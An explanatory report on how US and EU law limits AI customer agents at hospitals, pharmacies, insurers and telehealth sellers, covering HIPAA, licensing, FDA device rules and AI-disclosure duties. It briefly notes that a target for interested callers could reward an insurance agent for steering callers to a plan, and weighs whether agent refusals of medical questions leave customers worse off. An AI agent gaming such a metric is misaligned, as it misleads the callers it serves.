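# AI Customer Service Agents in Healthcare-Adjacent and Other Regulated Businesses: Legal Limits and How They Are Built In

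## What AI customer agents do and which rules reach them

An AI customer agent is a language model that talks with a company's customers by voice or text and can use the company's software on their behalf. Hospitals, pharmacies, health insurers and online sellers of prescription drugs now use these agents for work that call-centre staff used to do, such as confirming who is calling, moving appointments and ordering refills. These companies are healthcare-adjacent businesses, meaning they serve people about health products, coverage or appointments, whether or not they treat them. In the United States, the limits on what their agents may say and do come from privacy, consumer-protection, telephone, insurance and professional licensing laws, most of which predate the agents.

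Suppose a customer of a telehealth seller, a company that arranges online consultations and ships the drugs that result, types into the chat window: "My semaglutide refill is late. I doubled last week's dose and I've been vomiting. Can my husband change the delivery address?" Semaglutide is a prescription drug for diabetes and weight loss, and this customer evidently takes it once a week. The message raises at least these legal questions:

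- May the agent comment on the vomiting or the next dose, or would that be medical advice that only a licensed clinician may give?
- Must the agent pass the conversation to a person? Would a customer service representative do, or must it be a nurse or pharmacist, and how soon?
- Vomiting after a double dose may count as an adverse event, meaning a harmful medical occurrence in someone using a drug or device, whether or not the product caused it. Does the company have to report it, and to whom?
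- How can the agent establish that the account holder wrote the message?
- May the husband act on the account, and what may the agent tell him about the parcel while he does?
- May the agent change the address without a person's approval, even if the new one is in another state?
- May it release the refill, now that the customer has taken twice the usual amount?
- Must it disclose that it is software?
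- If the company later texts about the parcel, did the customer agree to automated texts?
- Which parts of all this must the company keep on record?

The answers depend on what the agent is able to do, and on what kind of company runs it.

### How an agent works

The language model receives the conversation so far as text and writes the next reply. On the phone, speech-recognition software usually transcribes the caller first. The deployer, the company that puts the agent in front of its customers, writes standing instructions that accompany every conversation and set out the agent's job, its tone and the subjects it should refuse. A general-purpose model is not a reliable source for one company's refund policy or opening hours, so the surrounding software finds the relevant company documents and adds passages from them to the text the model receives.

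To look something up or change a record, the model makes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to the company's software. The software carries out or refuses the request and returns the result to the model. Because the model never edits a record directly, ordinary program code can check each request before a record changes. The remaining part is escalation, which means handing the conversation to a person who is qualified and authorised to deal with it.

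Amazon Connect Health, from the cloud-computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS), puts these parts together for hospitals and clinics. AWS's *Announcing agentic AI for healthcare patient engagement in Amazon Connect (Preview)*, from November 2025, describes how the agent books a visit. It confirms the caller's identity and recognises that the call is about an appointment. It then finds a clinician from the patient's care team, checks insurance eligibility, asks which days and times suit the patient, offers currently open slots, books one and sends a confirmation. If the patient then asks for a wheelchair-accessible exam room, the agent transfers the call to an employee, who sees a summary of what the patient wanted, whether the identity check succeeded and why the agent transferred the call.

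A phone menu gives callers fixed options and plays recorded sentences, while a scripted chatbot matches the customer's words to a list of prepared replies. A compliance officer can read everything either system could tell a customer and approve it before launch. Nobody can do that for an agent, because it composes each reply during the conversation. Agents also take requests in any order. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, gives the example of a patient who books an appointment, requests a refill and asks about parking in one call. A menu would probably have sent the semaglutide customer to "orders and deliveries", and the company might never have learned about the vomiting.

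The scope of Amazon's agent grew on 17 November 2026. AWS's *Amazon Connect Health* now lists five functions for patients, all past the preview stage:

- an identity check against the patient's electronic health record;
- scheduling, rescheduling and cancelling appointments;
- refill and renewal requests, refill status, and the choice of pickup or delivery;
- a link, by email or text message, to reset the password of the patient portal;
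- answers to common questions about parking, directions and the like, with no power to change anything.

Patients verify their identity once and can then move between tasks or resume an unfinished one on a later call, according to Pennic (2026), in *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access*. Requests for controlled substances and consultations about medication always go to a pharmacist. AWS told Kayser that the agents give no clinical advice and transfer urgent calls, frustrated patients and anyone who asks for a person. Each health system can let the agent book directly or have it pass the patient's preferences to staff. It can also define further reasons for a transfer, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect Health FAQs*.

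Early results come from two hospital systems. At UC San Diego Health, where calls had averaged four minutes, AWS reports saving about one minute per call, or roughly 630 staff hours a week, which implies about 38,000 calls a week. Temple Health in Philadelphia has used the identity check on thousands of calls each week since June and is only now adding prescriptions and password resets. These are the vendor's own figures for time saved, mostly on verification. They don't measure how often the agent verified the wrong person or how well it handles refills.

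### Rules for organisations and rules for activities

HIPAA, the US law whose rules protect health information held by certain health organisations and their contractors, applies according to the type of organisation. The current regulation, eCFR's *§ 160.102 Applicability*, lists health plans, health care clearinghouses (firms that convert health data into or out of standard formats) and health care providers that send health information electronically in connection with certain standard transactions. These are called covered entities. The electronic transactions condition applies only to providers, so a health insurer is a covered entity even if it handles its transactions on paper.

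Whether HIPAA covers a provider depends on what counts as a "transaction". Guidance from Ohio State University gives insurance claims, benefit eligibility inquiries and referral authorisation requests as examples. It explains that using email does not bring a provider under HIPAA, but sending claims through a billing service does. A clinic that takes only cash and never conducts these transactions with an insurer can therefore fall outside HIPAA even if it uses modern software.

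A business associate is anyone outside a covered entity's workforce who creates, receives, maintains or transmits protected health information on the entity's behalf for a regulated function, according to the regulatory definition reproduced by NIST, the US standards agency. Protected health information is identifiable information about health, care or payment for care that a covered entity or its business associate holds. The American Academy of Pediatrics lists answering services among the typical examples of business associates. A vendor whose AI agent answers a clinic's phone and looks up its patients does much the same work with the same information, so it belongs in the same category. The US health department, HHS, requires a written contract between the covered entity and the business associate, which is also directly liable under parts of HIPAA. A company that is neither a covered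 entity nor a business associate does not have to comply with HIPAA.

Other rules depend on what a company does. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) restricts automated and artificial-voice calls and texts, and it applies equally to a mattress shop and a pharmacy that make such calls. State law allows only licence holders to sell insurance or practise medicine. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and the FTC, which enforces it, applies that ban to health data whether or not HIPAA also covers the company. Five businesses show how the two sorts of rule combine.

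| Business | Position under HIPAA | Activities that bring in other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Covered entity, since it bills insurers electronically | Medical advice, reminder calls |
| Pharmacy | Covered entity on the same condition | Dispensing, advice on medicines, refill texts |
| Health insurer | Covered entity in every case | Selling and enrolling, marketing calls |
| Cash-only telehealth seller | Often outside, unless it handles data for a covered clinic or pharmacy | Prescribing through clinicians, subscriptions, advertising |
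| Wellness app | Outside, unless it works for a covered entity | Health claims, subscriptions, storing health records |

The telehealth seller is the hardest to classify under HIPAA. Hims & Hers is a large American example. Its *Informed Consent Regarding Use of Telehealth* (2026) has customers agree to pay the full cost themselves and to submit no claim to any public or private insurer. Separate clinicians provide the care, and partner pharmacies fill the prescriptions. The company's privacy policy, as captured in ConductAtlas' *HIPAA Covered Entity Disclaimer* in September 2026, states that the company is not a covered entity and that HIPAA "may not apply" to customers' dealings with it or with those clinicians and pharmacies. HIPAA could still reach part of the business. A partner pharmacy that bills insurers for its other customers could well be a covered entity, and a seller that handled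 protected health information on its behalf would then be a business associate for that part of its business. Hims & Hers' *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy*, written for state privacy laws, allows for this by excluding any data that HIPAA protects. Whether HIPAA applies depends on the regulation's definitions, regardless of a company's disclaimer.

A wellness app can also come under HIPAA. The *Notice regarding HIPAA and our Privacy Policies* for a Mayo Clinic diet programme says that the programme becomes a business associate when it handles protected health information for a provider or health plan. An app that sells directly to consumers stays outside HIPAA but may come under the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires vendors of personal health records to tell customers and the government about breaches. The FTC does not apply that rule to organisations under HIPAA, which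 have their own breach rule.

Companies outside HIPAA can still be sued over how they handle health information. In August 2026 the FTC, with Utah and California, sued Hims & Hers in federal court. They allege that the company shared customers' health information with Meta, Snap and others after promising privacy, charged people almost as soon as they submitted an intake form, and made subscriptions hard to cancel. According to Morgan Lewis' *FTC and State Enforcement Action Highlights Expanding Privacy Risks* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the nine counts rest on general consumer-protection law rather than a traditional health-privacy statute. Hims & Hers disputes the claims, and no court has ruled on them. The complaint, as the FTC describes it, is not about AI agents, but it alleges that before 2023 most customers could cancel only by contacting customer service by phone, email or chat,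 the channels where companies now use agents. A company whose agent kept steering people away from cancelling would risk the same charge.

### Rules written for human staff

HIPAA defines covered entities by kind of organisation, so a business's status does not depend on whether a receptionist or a program answers the phone. The FTC tells companies to consider everything the business "says or implies" about health data. If a customer is told that only her doctor will see her intake form, and the company in fact sends it to advertisers, the assurance is misleading whether it comes from a human representative or a language model. The duty not to mislead her rests with the company in both cases.

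*CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in regulated customer service, already grades agents against existing rules such as Regulation E, the US rule on disputed electronic payments. It uses rule cards, which link each legal duty to when it applies, what the agent must do and what evidence shows that the agent did it. In one task, the agent must give a disclosure before asking the customer to confirm a draft filing. To grade this, the researchers had to decide what in the transcript would count as giving the disclosure in time.

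Replacing a person with an AI agent can change which rules apply. A clinic's own receptionist belongs to its workforce, but an outside vendor whose agent takes over the receptionist's calls is a business associate, so the clinic needs a contract that it did not need before. Licensing laws assume a person who can pass an examination and lose a licence, so an agent cannot take a pharmacist's place merely because it gives correct answers. Other rules apply specifically to machines, including the TCPA's limits on artificial voices and a growing number of state AI laws. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes a Trump administration framework under which federal law would override many of these state laws, but in May 2026 the framework was a set of recommendations to Congress and had no legal force.

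### Five kinds of rule

For someone building or checking an agent, knowing what behaviour a statute governs is more useful than knowing its name. The rules fall into five kinds.

1. What may not be said. Medical advice from someone without a licence belongs here, and so does a promise of privacy that the company does not keep.
2. What must be said. The date of the next subscription charge is one example, and in some places so is the fact that the customer is talking to software.
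3. Who may be told. The husband may know all about the semaglutide, or nothing.
4. What may be done. This covers changes to the account, such as a new address, a refill, a charge or a cancellation.
5. What must be recorded. Consent to automated calls and reports of adverse events are the usual cases.

One statute can contain several kinds of rule. The federal subscription claims in the Hims & Hers case concern disclosure, consent and cancellation, so they involve both what the company had to tell customers and what it could do to their accounts. A customer's request can also fall under more than one kind of rule. If the husband asks to change the address, the agent needs authority to make the change and must not reveal the prescription to him while checking whether he has permission.

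## Where information ends and professional advice begins

Answers about a medicine fall into three categories. General information, such as how to store semaglutide, is the same for everyone, and an agent may give it to any customer. Record information is what the company already holds about a customer, such as the dose their clinician prescribed or the day their last parcel left, and an agent may give it to that customer once they have proved their identity. Individual professional advice means applying medical knowledge to one person's condition to tell them what is wrong or what to do. State licensing law reserves this advice for professionals, with narrow exceptions such as state-approved trials of AI prescribing.

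The difficulty is that one sentence can be information in one conversation and advice in the next.

### How state law draws the line

Each state defines the practice of medicine in its own words. New York's Education Law defines it as diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing "for any human disease, pain, injury, deformity or physical condition". This definition applies whether or not the person charges or claims to be a doctor. In Texas, a person who diagnoses or treats is practicing medicine only if they also publicly profess to be a physician or charge for the service. California forbids unlicensed people from diagnosing or treating, and from advertising that they do.

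The two main tests in these statutes are whether someone applied medical knowledge to a person's condition and whether they presented themselves as a professional, which is called "holding out". Lawyers also ask about reliance, but that test comes mostly from negligence law, where a duty of care can arise because a patient reasonably relied on what someone told them. A chat-window disclaimer such as "This is not medical advice" helps a company argue that its agent never posed as a clinician. It helps much less under New York's definition if the agent then tells the customer which dose to take.

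Pharmacy law, by contrast, makes advice a duty. Federal Medicaid law requires states to have pharmacists offer counselling to Medicaid patients who bring in a prescription, and most states have extended the duty to other patients. The federal list of topics includes common severe side effects, what to do if they occur, and what to do about a missed dose, but it leaves the choice of what to discuss to the pharmacist's professional judgment. Anyone may read publicly available missed-dose instructions aloud, but deciding which instructions a particular patient needs requires a licence.

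Many states let a technician or clerk offer patient counselling but allow only a pharmacist or supervised intern to provide it. An AI agent could plausibly make the offer by asking whether the customer wants to speak to a pharmacist and recording the answer. A state pharmacy board might still interpret its rule as requiring a person to make the offer.

### One drug, five questions

| Customer's question | Kind of answer | May the agent answer? |
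|---|---|---|
| What is the label's rule on missed doses? | General information | Yes, from the label of the right product |
| What dose did my clinician prescribe? | Customer's own record | Yes, after an identity check |
| I missed Monday's injection and it's Thursday. Is it too late? | A published rule applied to one person's dates | Disputed |
| I doubled last week's dose. Should I skip tonight's? | Individual advice | No |
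| Is this vomiting serious? | Individual advice | No, though emergency instructions are disputed |

Even to answer a question from a drug's label, the agent may need the customer's record to find out which product they take. Under the label for Ozempic, a weekly semaglutide injection, patients who miss a dose should take it within five days, or else skip it and inject on the next usual day. Semaglutide also comes as a daily tablet, and patients who miss one should wait for the next day's. Compounded semaglutide, which a pharmacy mixes itself, has no FDA-approved label.

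The customer who missed Monday's semaglutide injection needs only a subtraction to apply the leaflet's missed-dose rule. An agent that does the subtraction is arguably giving information, because it adds no medical knowledge and anyone with the leaflet could do the same. But "yes, take it now" is an instruction to one person, and the agent may not have been told that this person is planning a pregnancy or has an operation on Friday, which are both reasons to ask a clinician. The practice statutes don't settle whether the answer is information or advice. A cautious deployer has the agent quote the rule and leaves the subtraction to the customer, which protects the company more than it helps the customer.

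Tonight's dose is a clearer case. The missed-dose passage doesn't apply, because this customer took too much of the drug. Answering soundly means weighing the size of the dose, the symptoms and semaglutide's half-life of about a week, and that is treatment in New York's sense. An agent that works by finding relevant documents can give a dangerous answer here, because the missed-dose passage is probably the closest match it will find. If it tells this customer that patients should take the next dose on the regularly scheduled day, it has in effect told them to inject tonight, which is bad advice for this customer even though the statement is accurate as general information.

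Deciding whether the vomiting is serious is diagnosis. The agent can still say that the label lists severe vomiting among the effects of overdoses with this class of drug, and give the number of a poison centre. People disagree about whether it can also say "go to an emergency department now". That instruction resembles the triage that nurses do on telephone advice lines, but it also resembles the recorded message at many clinics that tells callers to hang up and dial 911 in an emergency. However, every caller hears the same recording, while the agent would be responding to one person's symptoms.

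### When the agent becomes a medical device

State law governs who may give advice. Federal law may also apply to the software that gives it, because a program can be a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may require a manufacturer to obtain clearance or approval before selling a device.

A program is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, unless a statutory exclusion applies. Under the FDA's software policy, labelling, advertising and the maker's oral or written statements can show that intention. An agent that only tracks parcels is not a medical device, but advertising the same agent as a place to ask what to do about side effects is evidence that the company intends a medical use. The policy also treats whoever wrote the specifications as the manufacturer, rather than a programmer who only followed them. A telehealth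 seller that specifies a dosing feature could therefore be the manufacturer even if an outside vendor wrote all the code.

In 2016 Congress excluded some "clinical decision support" software, meaning programs that help with decisions about diagnosis or treatment. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final but non-binding guidance that the agency reissued on 29 January with a minor correction, explains the four conditions. The software must:

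- not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as continuous glucose readings;
- display, analyse or print medical information;
- support or provide recommendations to a health care professional;
- let that professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The exclusion depends on a professional being able to check the software's suggestions. A nurse can compare a suggestion with what she sees in the patient and with her own training, and reject it, but most patients can't. The FDA therefore treats software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device. One of its examples is software that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose from the food eaten, blood glucose and planned exercise. This software doesn't qualify for the exclusion because the user is not a professional and the decision is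 urgent. An agent that told the semaglutide customer to skip tonight's dose would be giving similar advice.

Whether the exclusion applies can depend on who receives the text. Suppose the agent drafts options for a pharmacist, with the label passages attached, and the pharmacist decides what to tell the customer. The FDA counts pharmacists as health care professionals, so the draft might qualify. It probably would not qualify if the customer were vomiting now, because the FDA assumes that a professional facing an urgent decision has too little time to check the software's reasoning.

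The FDA may choose not to enforce its rules against patient software that meets the definition, and it publishes a list of lower-risk functions that it treats this way. The list includes medication reminders, symptom checklists that suggest possible conditions and when to see a professional, and questionnaires that recommend the right type of health care facility. It also includes reports on side effects and drug interactions based on a person's age, diagnosis and current medicines, so tailoring information to an individual isn't enough by itself to trigger FDA enforcement. But the FDA's decision not to enforce isn't a state licence, and a state could still allege unlicensed practice over a symptom checker on the list.

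Generative AI is hard to fit into this scheme because one chat can do all of these things within ten minutes. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, asked for comments by 19 October on how to judge the risk. It grades a function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The paper is not guidance, even in draft, and changes no policy.

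The FDA discussion paper's examples, as reported in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), place advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy at the low end. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain or how to adjust long-acting insulin ranks high, even though the software only supplies words. An instruction is still an instruction when the software adds "talk to your doctor." Innolitics sells regulatory services to device makers, but law firms describe the same framework. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes the agency's concern that a chat may begin with general information and grow more directive with each turn, a change that a deployer would miss if it tested only single questions.

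The chest-pain example fits poorly with the older list, which classes a questionnaire that recommends a type of facility as lower risk. The most likely way to reconcile them is by severity, so that advice to visit a walk-in clinic for a rash would stay on the list and advice about chest pain would not, but the FDA has not drawn that line. It also has not said which generative functions are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this the threshold question for many developers and adds that some agents that plan and carry out multi-step tasks may fall outside device law.

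Innolitics cites one precedent, the FDA's December 2025 clearance of UpDoc. UpDoc uses a language model to talk with patients but follows a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision. MedTech Dive nonetheless reported, after the August paper, that no device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way". The two accounts may differ over whether a model that only handles the conversation counts as regulated use of generative AI.

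### Therapy bans that leave room for the front desk

Several states have set this boundary by law for mental health. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, reminders, billing, insurance claims and some record-keeping. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, produce treatment plans without review, or detect emotions or mental states. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. Self-help material that does not claim to be therapy is exempt.

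The act's permission for administrative work may not fully cover an agent that answers a therapist's phone. The act describes administrative support as tasks "that do not involve communication", then gives appointment scheduling as an example. The legislature presumably meant therapeutic communication, since scheduling requires some communication, but the act's definition of therapeutic communication includes offering empathy in response to emotional distress. If a client rings to move a session and mentions that her mother has died, a receptionist would say "I'm so sorry" as a courtesy. The same remark from the agent might fall under the ban, depending on whether anyone intended it to address the client's mental health. The rule on detecting emotions causes a similar problem for a therapist who wants an agent to transfer frustrated callers to staff, as Amazon's agent for hospitals does,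 because the software would have to recognise frustration.

Nevada focuses more on what a company claims. The Nevada Legislature's *AB406* (2025) restricts AI providers from making claims that would lead people to believe a system can provide, or is qualified to provide, mental or behavioural health care. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025), the law also prohibits licensed providers from using AI in direct care. They may use it for administrative support, but must personally check any billing or session notes it has handled. Violators face a civil penalty of up to $15,000, according to Gigafact's *Does Nevada ban AI therapists?* (2025).

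Five more states restricted AI therapy chatbots in 2026 (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). Colorado's law took effect on 12 August. Utah allows such chatbots if they disclose that they are AI and protect users' data (Quartz, 2026), so the same product can be lawful in Utah and count as illegal therapy in Illinois. Texas and Pennsylvania passed no AI therapy law but pursued companies under existing consumer-protection and medical-licensing rules, so a company can face enforcement even in a state whose legislature has not mentioned AI.

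### Selling insurance without a licence

Insurance law restricts who may sell insurance, much as medical law restricts who may treat patients. Most states follow a model law from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners that forbids anyone without a licence to sell, solicit or negotiate insurance. Selling means exchanging an insurance contract for money on an insurer's behalf. Soliciting means attempting a sale, or urging someone to apply for a particular kind of insurance from a particular company. Negotiating includes advising a prospective buyer directly about the benefits or terms of a particular contract.

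Insurance licensing is stricter than medicine in one respect. Anyone may read a drug label to a patient, but a broker's representative who discusses with a prospective buyer whether a named plan covers semaglutide may already be negotiating, which requires a licence, even if everything they say comes from the plan's brochure. A representative needs no licence to collect the caller's date of birth and postcode, but clearly needs one to say "the second plan would suit you better".

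eHealth, an American broker that offers plans from more than 180 insurers, designed its voice agent Alice around this division. Its busiest time is the enrolment period for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The period lasts about 54 days, and callers could wait for hours. "There are very strict rules about what you can and cannot say", the company's Atul Kumar told Vartabedian (2026), in *A health insurance agency’s journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent*.

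eHealth began piloting Alice in February 2025 with calls outside business hours, and that April announced it as a "non-licensed agent" (eHealth, 2025). Alice collects personal details and plan preferences, checks initial eligibility, gives the necessary disclosures and passes the caller to a licensed person who reviews the options. By November, Alice was answering all after-hours enquiries about Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's own plan, as well as daytime calls when staff were busy (eHealth, 2025). It had also taken on service calls that don't require an opinion about a plan. On these calls, it gives general information on application status and ID cards, supplies the insurer's billing number and starts the opt-out process for people who no longer want calls.

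eHealth's own figures from April show that 34.5% of Alice's callers expressed interest in buying a plan, compared with 18.5% for human screeners. Its November figures were 30.9% and 24.4%, so the gap had shrunk from 16 percentage points to 6.5. eHealth did not describe a randomised comparison. Alice answers at once, and callers who had waited for a person may have been less keen by the time they reached one. destinationCRM's *eHealth Gives Callers the Regal Treatment* reports a "27 percent higher purchase rate", but that number comes from comparing 30.9% with 24.4%, which measure stated interest, not purchases. The share of callers who rated the experience "exceptional" rose from 60% to 77%.

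None of these numbers measure how often Alice strayed into negotiating. A target for increasing the number of interested callers even slightly rewards the wrong behavior, because an agent could raise the figure by praising a particular insurer's plan. According to destinationCRM, eHealth's main safeguard for required wording is to have Alice read approved disclosures verbatim and to log every conversation. The company also shortened long disclaimers and moved them later in the call because people were hanging up, a change that Medicare's sales-call rules may limit. The rest of the conversation has no fixed script, and Kumar concedes in MedCity News' *Empathy Meets Efficiency* that such agents are "never fully predictable".

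During the pilot, eHealth also learned that an efficient agent could seem cold, so it retrained Alice to be patient and to offer condolences when a caller's spouse has died. Those condolences raise no licensing question for an insurance broker, but they could for a therapist in Illinois whose AI agent said the same words.

Investment law also distinguishes tailored from general advice. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a publisher who sent the same impersonal commentary to every newsletter subscriber did not need to register as an adviser. Unlike medical licensing, investment law lets a firm register and then give personal advice through software, as "robo-advisers" do, if the firm meets an adviser's duties.

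### What strict limits cost

Strict limits do not stop people from asking. *Almost half of Americans use AI to review health plans* (Casolo, 2026) reports that 48% of respondents in an October 2026 eHealth survey of more than 1,000 Americans had used an AI tool to review health insurance. A customer whose pharmacy's agent refuses a question can ask a general chatbot, which will often answer without knowing the prescription. The refusal may leave that customer with a worse answer than the pharmacy's agent could have given.

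Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues more broadly that such bans could deny people a safe and effective new form of treatment. That would have to be proved for each chatbot, but the Illinois act has no exception for one that has been proved safe and effective. The FDA's discussion paper at least sketches a way to prove it, with tests of clinical knowledge and safety behaviour followed by trials in realistic settings. The paper also treats needless referral as a harm, so an agent that sends everybody to an emergency department would also score badly.

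Some defenders of limits on AI advice have a professional stake in them. *Will AI replace Medicare agents?* (Rupe, 2026) describes a letter-writing campaign by Health Agents for America, which represents people whose work AI might replace. The campaign followed a suggestion by the head of the Medicare agency that AI could help people choose plans. The agency had issued no rule by the end of April. Another association, for insurance and financial advisers, accepted AI for repetitive tasks but doubted that it could weigh a client's health, finances and family together.

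The patient-safety argument holds even when nobody earns a commission. Patients usually cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one when both are fluent, and the agent cannot examine them. Customers also have more reason to trust a pharmacy's agent than a general chatbot, because it has access to their prescription and represents the company that filled it. That company earns money from the next refill, so it has a conflict of interest when advising whether to skip a dose. A pharmacist works under the same commercial pressure but can lose their licence for giving in to it.

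How much harm a refusal does depends on how soon a professional is available. At three in the afternoon, the AI agent can say that it can't advise on doses and connect the customer to a pharmacist within a minute or two. But companies most want to use AI agents at night, when there may be no one to connect the customer to. Waiting until morning for a licensed agent does a Medicare shopper very little harm, but the semaglutide customer might be in hospital by then.

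## Telling customers they are talking to an AI

A customer who knows that no pharmacist is on the line can decide how far to trust what she hears about her medicine. Lawmakers protect that knowledge through three duties that companies often confuse:

- telling the customer that the speaker is an AI;
- labelling a message as AI-written;
- not implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice.

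The sender of a message may not be its author. A nurse may email a patient a reply that an AI drafted, and an AI agent may read out a notice that the legal department wrote. An agent that introduces itself as "Nurse Amy, your AI assistant" discloses that it is an AI but may still break California law by calling itself a nurse.

### California's rules on clinical messages and titles

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), usually called AB 3030, applies to health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health status. Since 1 January 2025 (*State Member Board Briefs*, 2025), each such message must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the top of an email and throughout a chat. On the phone, the patient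 must hear it at the start and end of the call.

AB 3030 does not cover appointment scheduling, billing or other clerical matters, or any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed. The review exception helps a clinic that drafts emails with AI, but it is little use on a phone call, where the patient hears each reply as soon as the agent composes it. The law sets no fine of its own. Facilities and clinics that violate it face the state's existing licensing enforcement, and physicians answer to their medical board.

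AB 3030 doesn't cover retail pharmacies or health insurers, so a pharmacy's agent can discuss side effects without the disclaimer that a clinic's agent would need. A telehealth seller may use one agent for both its delivery desk, which the law probably doesn't cover, and the medical group that writes the prescriptions, which it probably does.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), or AB 489, extends the state's criminal bans on using certain professional titles without a licence to the advertising and behaviour of AI systems. It also prohibits any term, letter or phrase implying that a licensed human is providing the system's advice. It covers anyone who develops or deploys an AI system, so both the vendor and the deployer can be liable. The conversation doesn't have to be clinical, and the text makes no exception for a system that discloses it is an AI. Each use is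 a separate violation, so an agent that signs a thousand messages "Dr. Maya" commits a thousand violations. The licensing boards enforce the law and can seek injunctions.

Phrases such as "our care team recommends" are the hard cases when the agent composed the recommendation itself. The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*, which gives 1 January 2026 as AB 489's operative date, reads the law broadly, treating clinical terminology as a possible violation if it could lead a consumer to think a licensed provider is involved. It also tells psychologists to disclose any use of AI, even in administrative work, although AB 489 requires no disclosure. A psychologist's scheduling agent therefore needs no disclaimer under either statute, but the board expects one.

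California may go further. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes AB 1979, which was still a bill in August. It would forbid clinics and hospitals to let AI independently perform a clinical function that requires a licence, even if they told the patient they were using AI. AI could still lawfully send reminders and help people find information.

### Utah and Texas

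The Utah Code's chapter *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires AI use to be disclosed in two situations. A business dealing with a consumer must disclose it if the consumer clearly and unambiguously asks. "Are you a real person?" would count, while "you sound odd" probably wouldn't. People in regulated occupations, such as physicians and pharmacists, must disclose it without being asked when a patient deals with generative AI in a "high-risk" interaction. An interaction is high-risk if it involves collecting sensitive information, such as health data, or giving personalised advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant decision. This notice must come at the start of a spoken interaction and before the start of a written one.

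The duty to disclose unprompted falls on the individual professional and applies "in the provision of regulated services". It clearly covers a physician whose agent asks patients about symptoms before a consultation, but it is less clear whether it covers a pharmacy's refill line when no pharmacist is supervising it. Utah narrowed both duties in 2025, and the law firm Alston & Bird notes that the duty to answer when asked excludes sales of insurance and securities. A customer who asks a broker's AI agent whether it is human may therefore have no right to an answer under this chapter, though a false answer could still be deceptive under other law.

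Utah can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation. It also offers a safe harbour, meaning protection from enforcement, to anyone whose agent clearly discloses at the start and throughout the interaction that it is generative AI, not human, or an AI assistant.

The Texas Business and Commerce Code's chapter *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires the provider of a health care service or treatment to tell the patient if an AI system is used "in relation to" it. The provider must do this no later than the date of the first service or treatment, but in an emergency may wait until it is reasonably possible. The notice must be clear, conspicuous and in plain language, but it can be a hyperlink to another page. It is required even if the AI is obvious.

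The law firm Reed Smith calls the wording of the Texas disclosure duty "clunky". The duty takes its content from a rule requiring government agencies to tell consumers that they are "interacting with" an AI system, so it is unclear whether software that works only in the background is covered. Reed Smith expects the authorities to require the notice before or at the time of the interaction. TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law* reports that a separate Texas law, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to disclose that use and review the AI's records.

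Only the Texas attorney general can sue under the 2026 chapter, and the provider first gets 60 days to fix the problem. After that, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable. A continuing violation can add as much as $40,000 a day. The statute doesn't settle whether a provider can cure a missed notice by sending it late.

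### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people are told they are dealing with an AI. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A pharmacy chain that builds its own agent is a provider. If it buys a finished agent and uses it unchanged, the vendor must build in the notice. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

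Customers must be told that they are dealing with an AI by the first interaction, unless this is obvious. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), that exception almost never applies in customer service. It covers only cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt, and the guidelines give help-desk chatbots as an example that still needs the notice. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is the word "assistant" alone, which could describe a person.

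One notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in settings where people are more easily misled, and it names health advice, insurance and complaints handling. An agent must also identify itself as an AI when a customer merely seems confused about what it is, which is a wider duty than Utah's.

Article 50 requires providers to label AI-generated text, audio and images with machine-readable marks, which customers may never notice. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks. The grace period did not cover the duty to tell customers they are talking to an AI.

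### A billing call that turns clinical

Suppose a patient phones the clinic that prescribes her semaglutide, and an AI agent answers. The table shows where each law's duty would begin if that law applied to the call.

| Point in the call | Duty that begins |
|---|---|
| The agent says hello | EU: it must identify itself as an AI. AB 489: it may not use a clinical title, now or later |
| She asks why the clinic charged her twice | None, since AB 3030 exempts billing |
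| She asks whether she is talking to a person | Utah: it must say that it is an AI |
| She says that she doubled her dose and has been vomiting, and the agent records it | Utah: the interaction is arguably high-risk, because the agent is now collecting health data |
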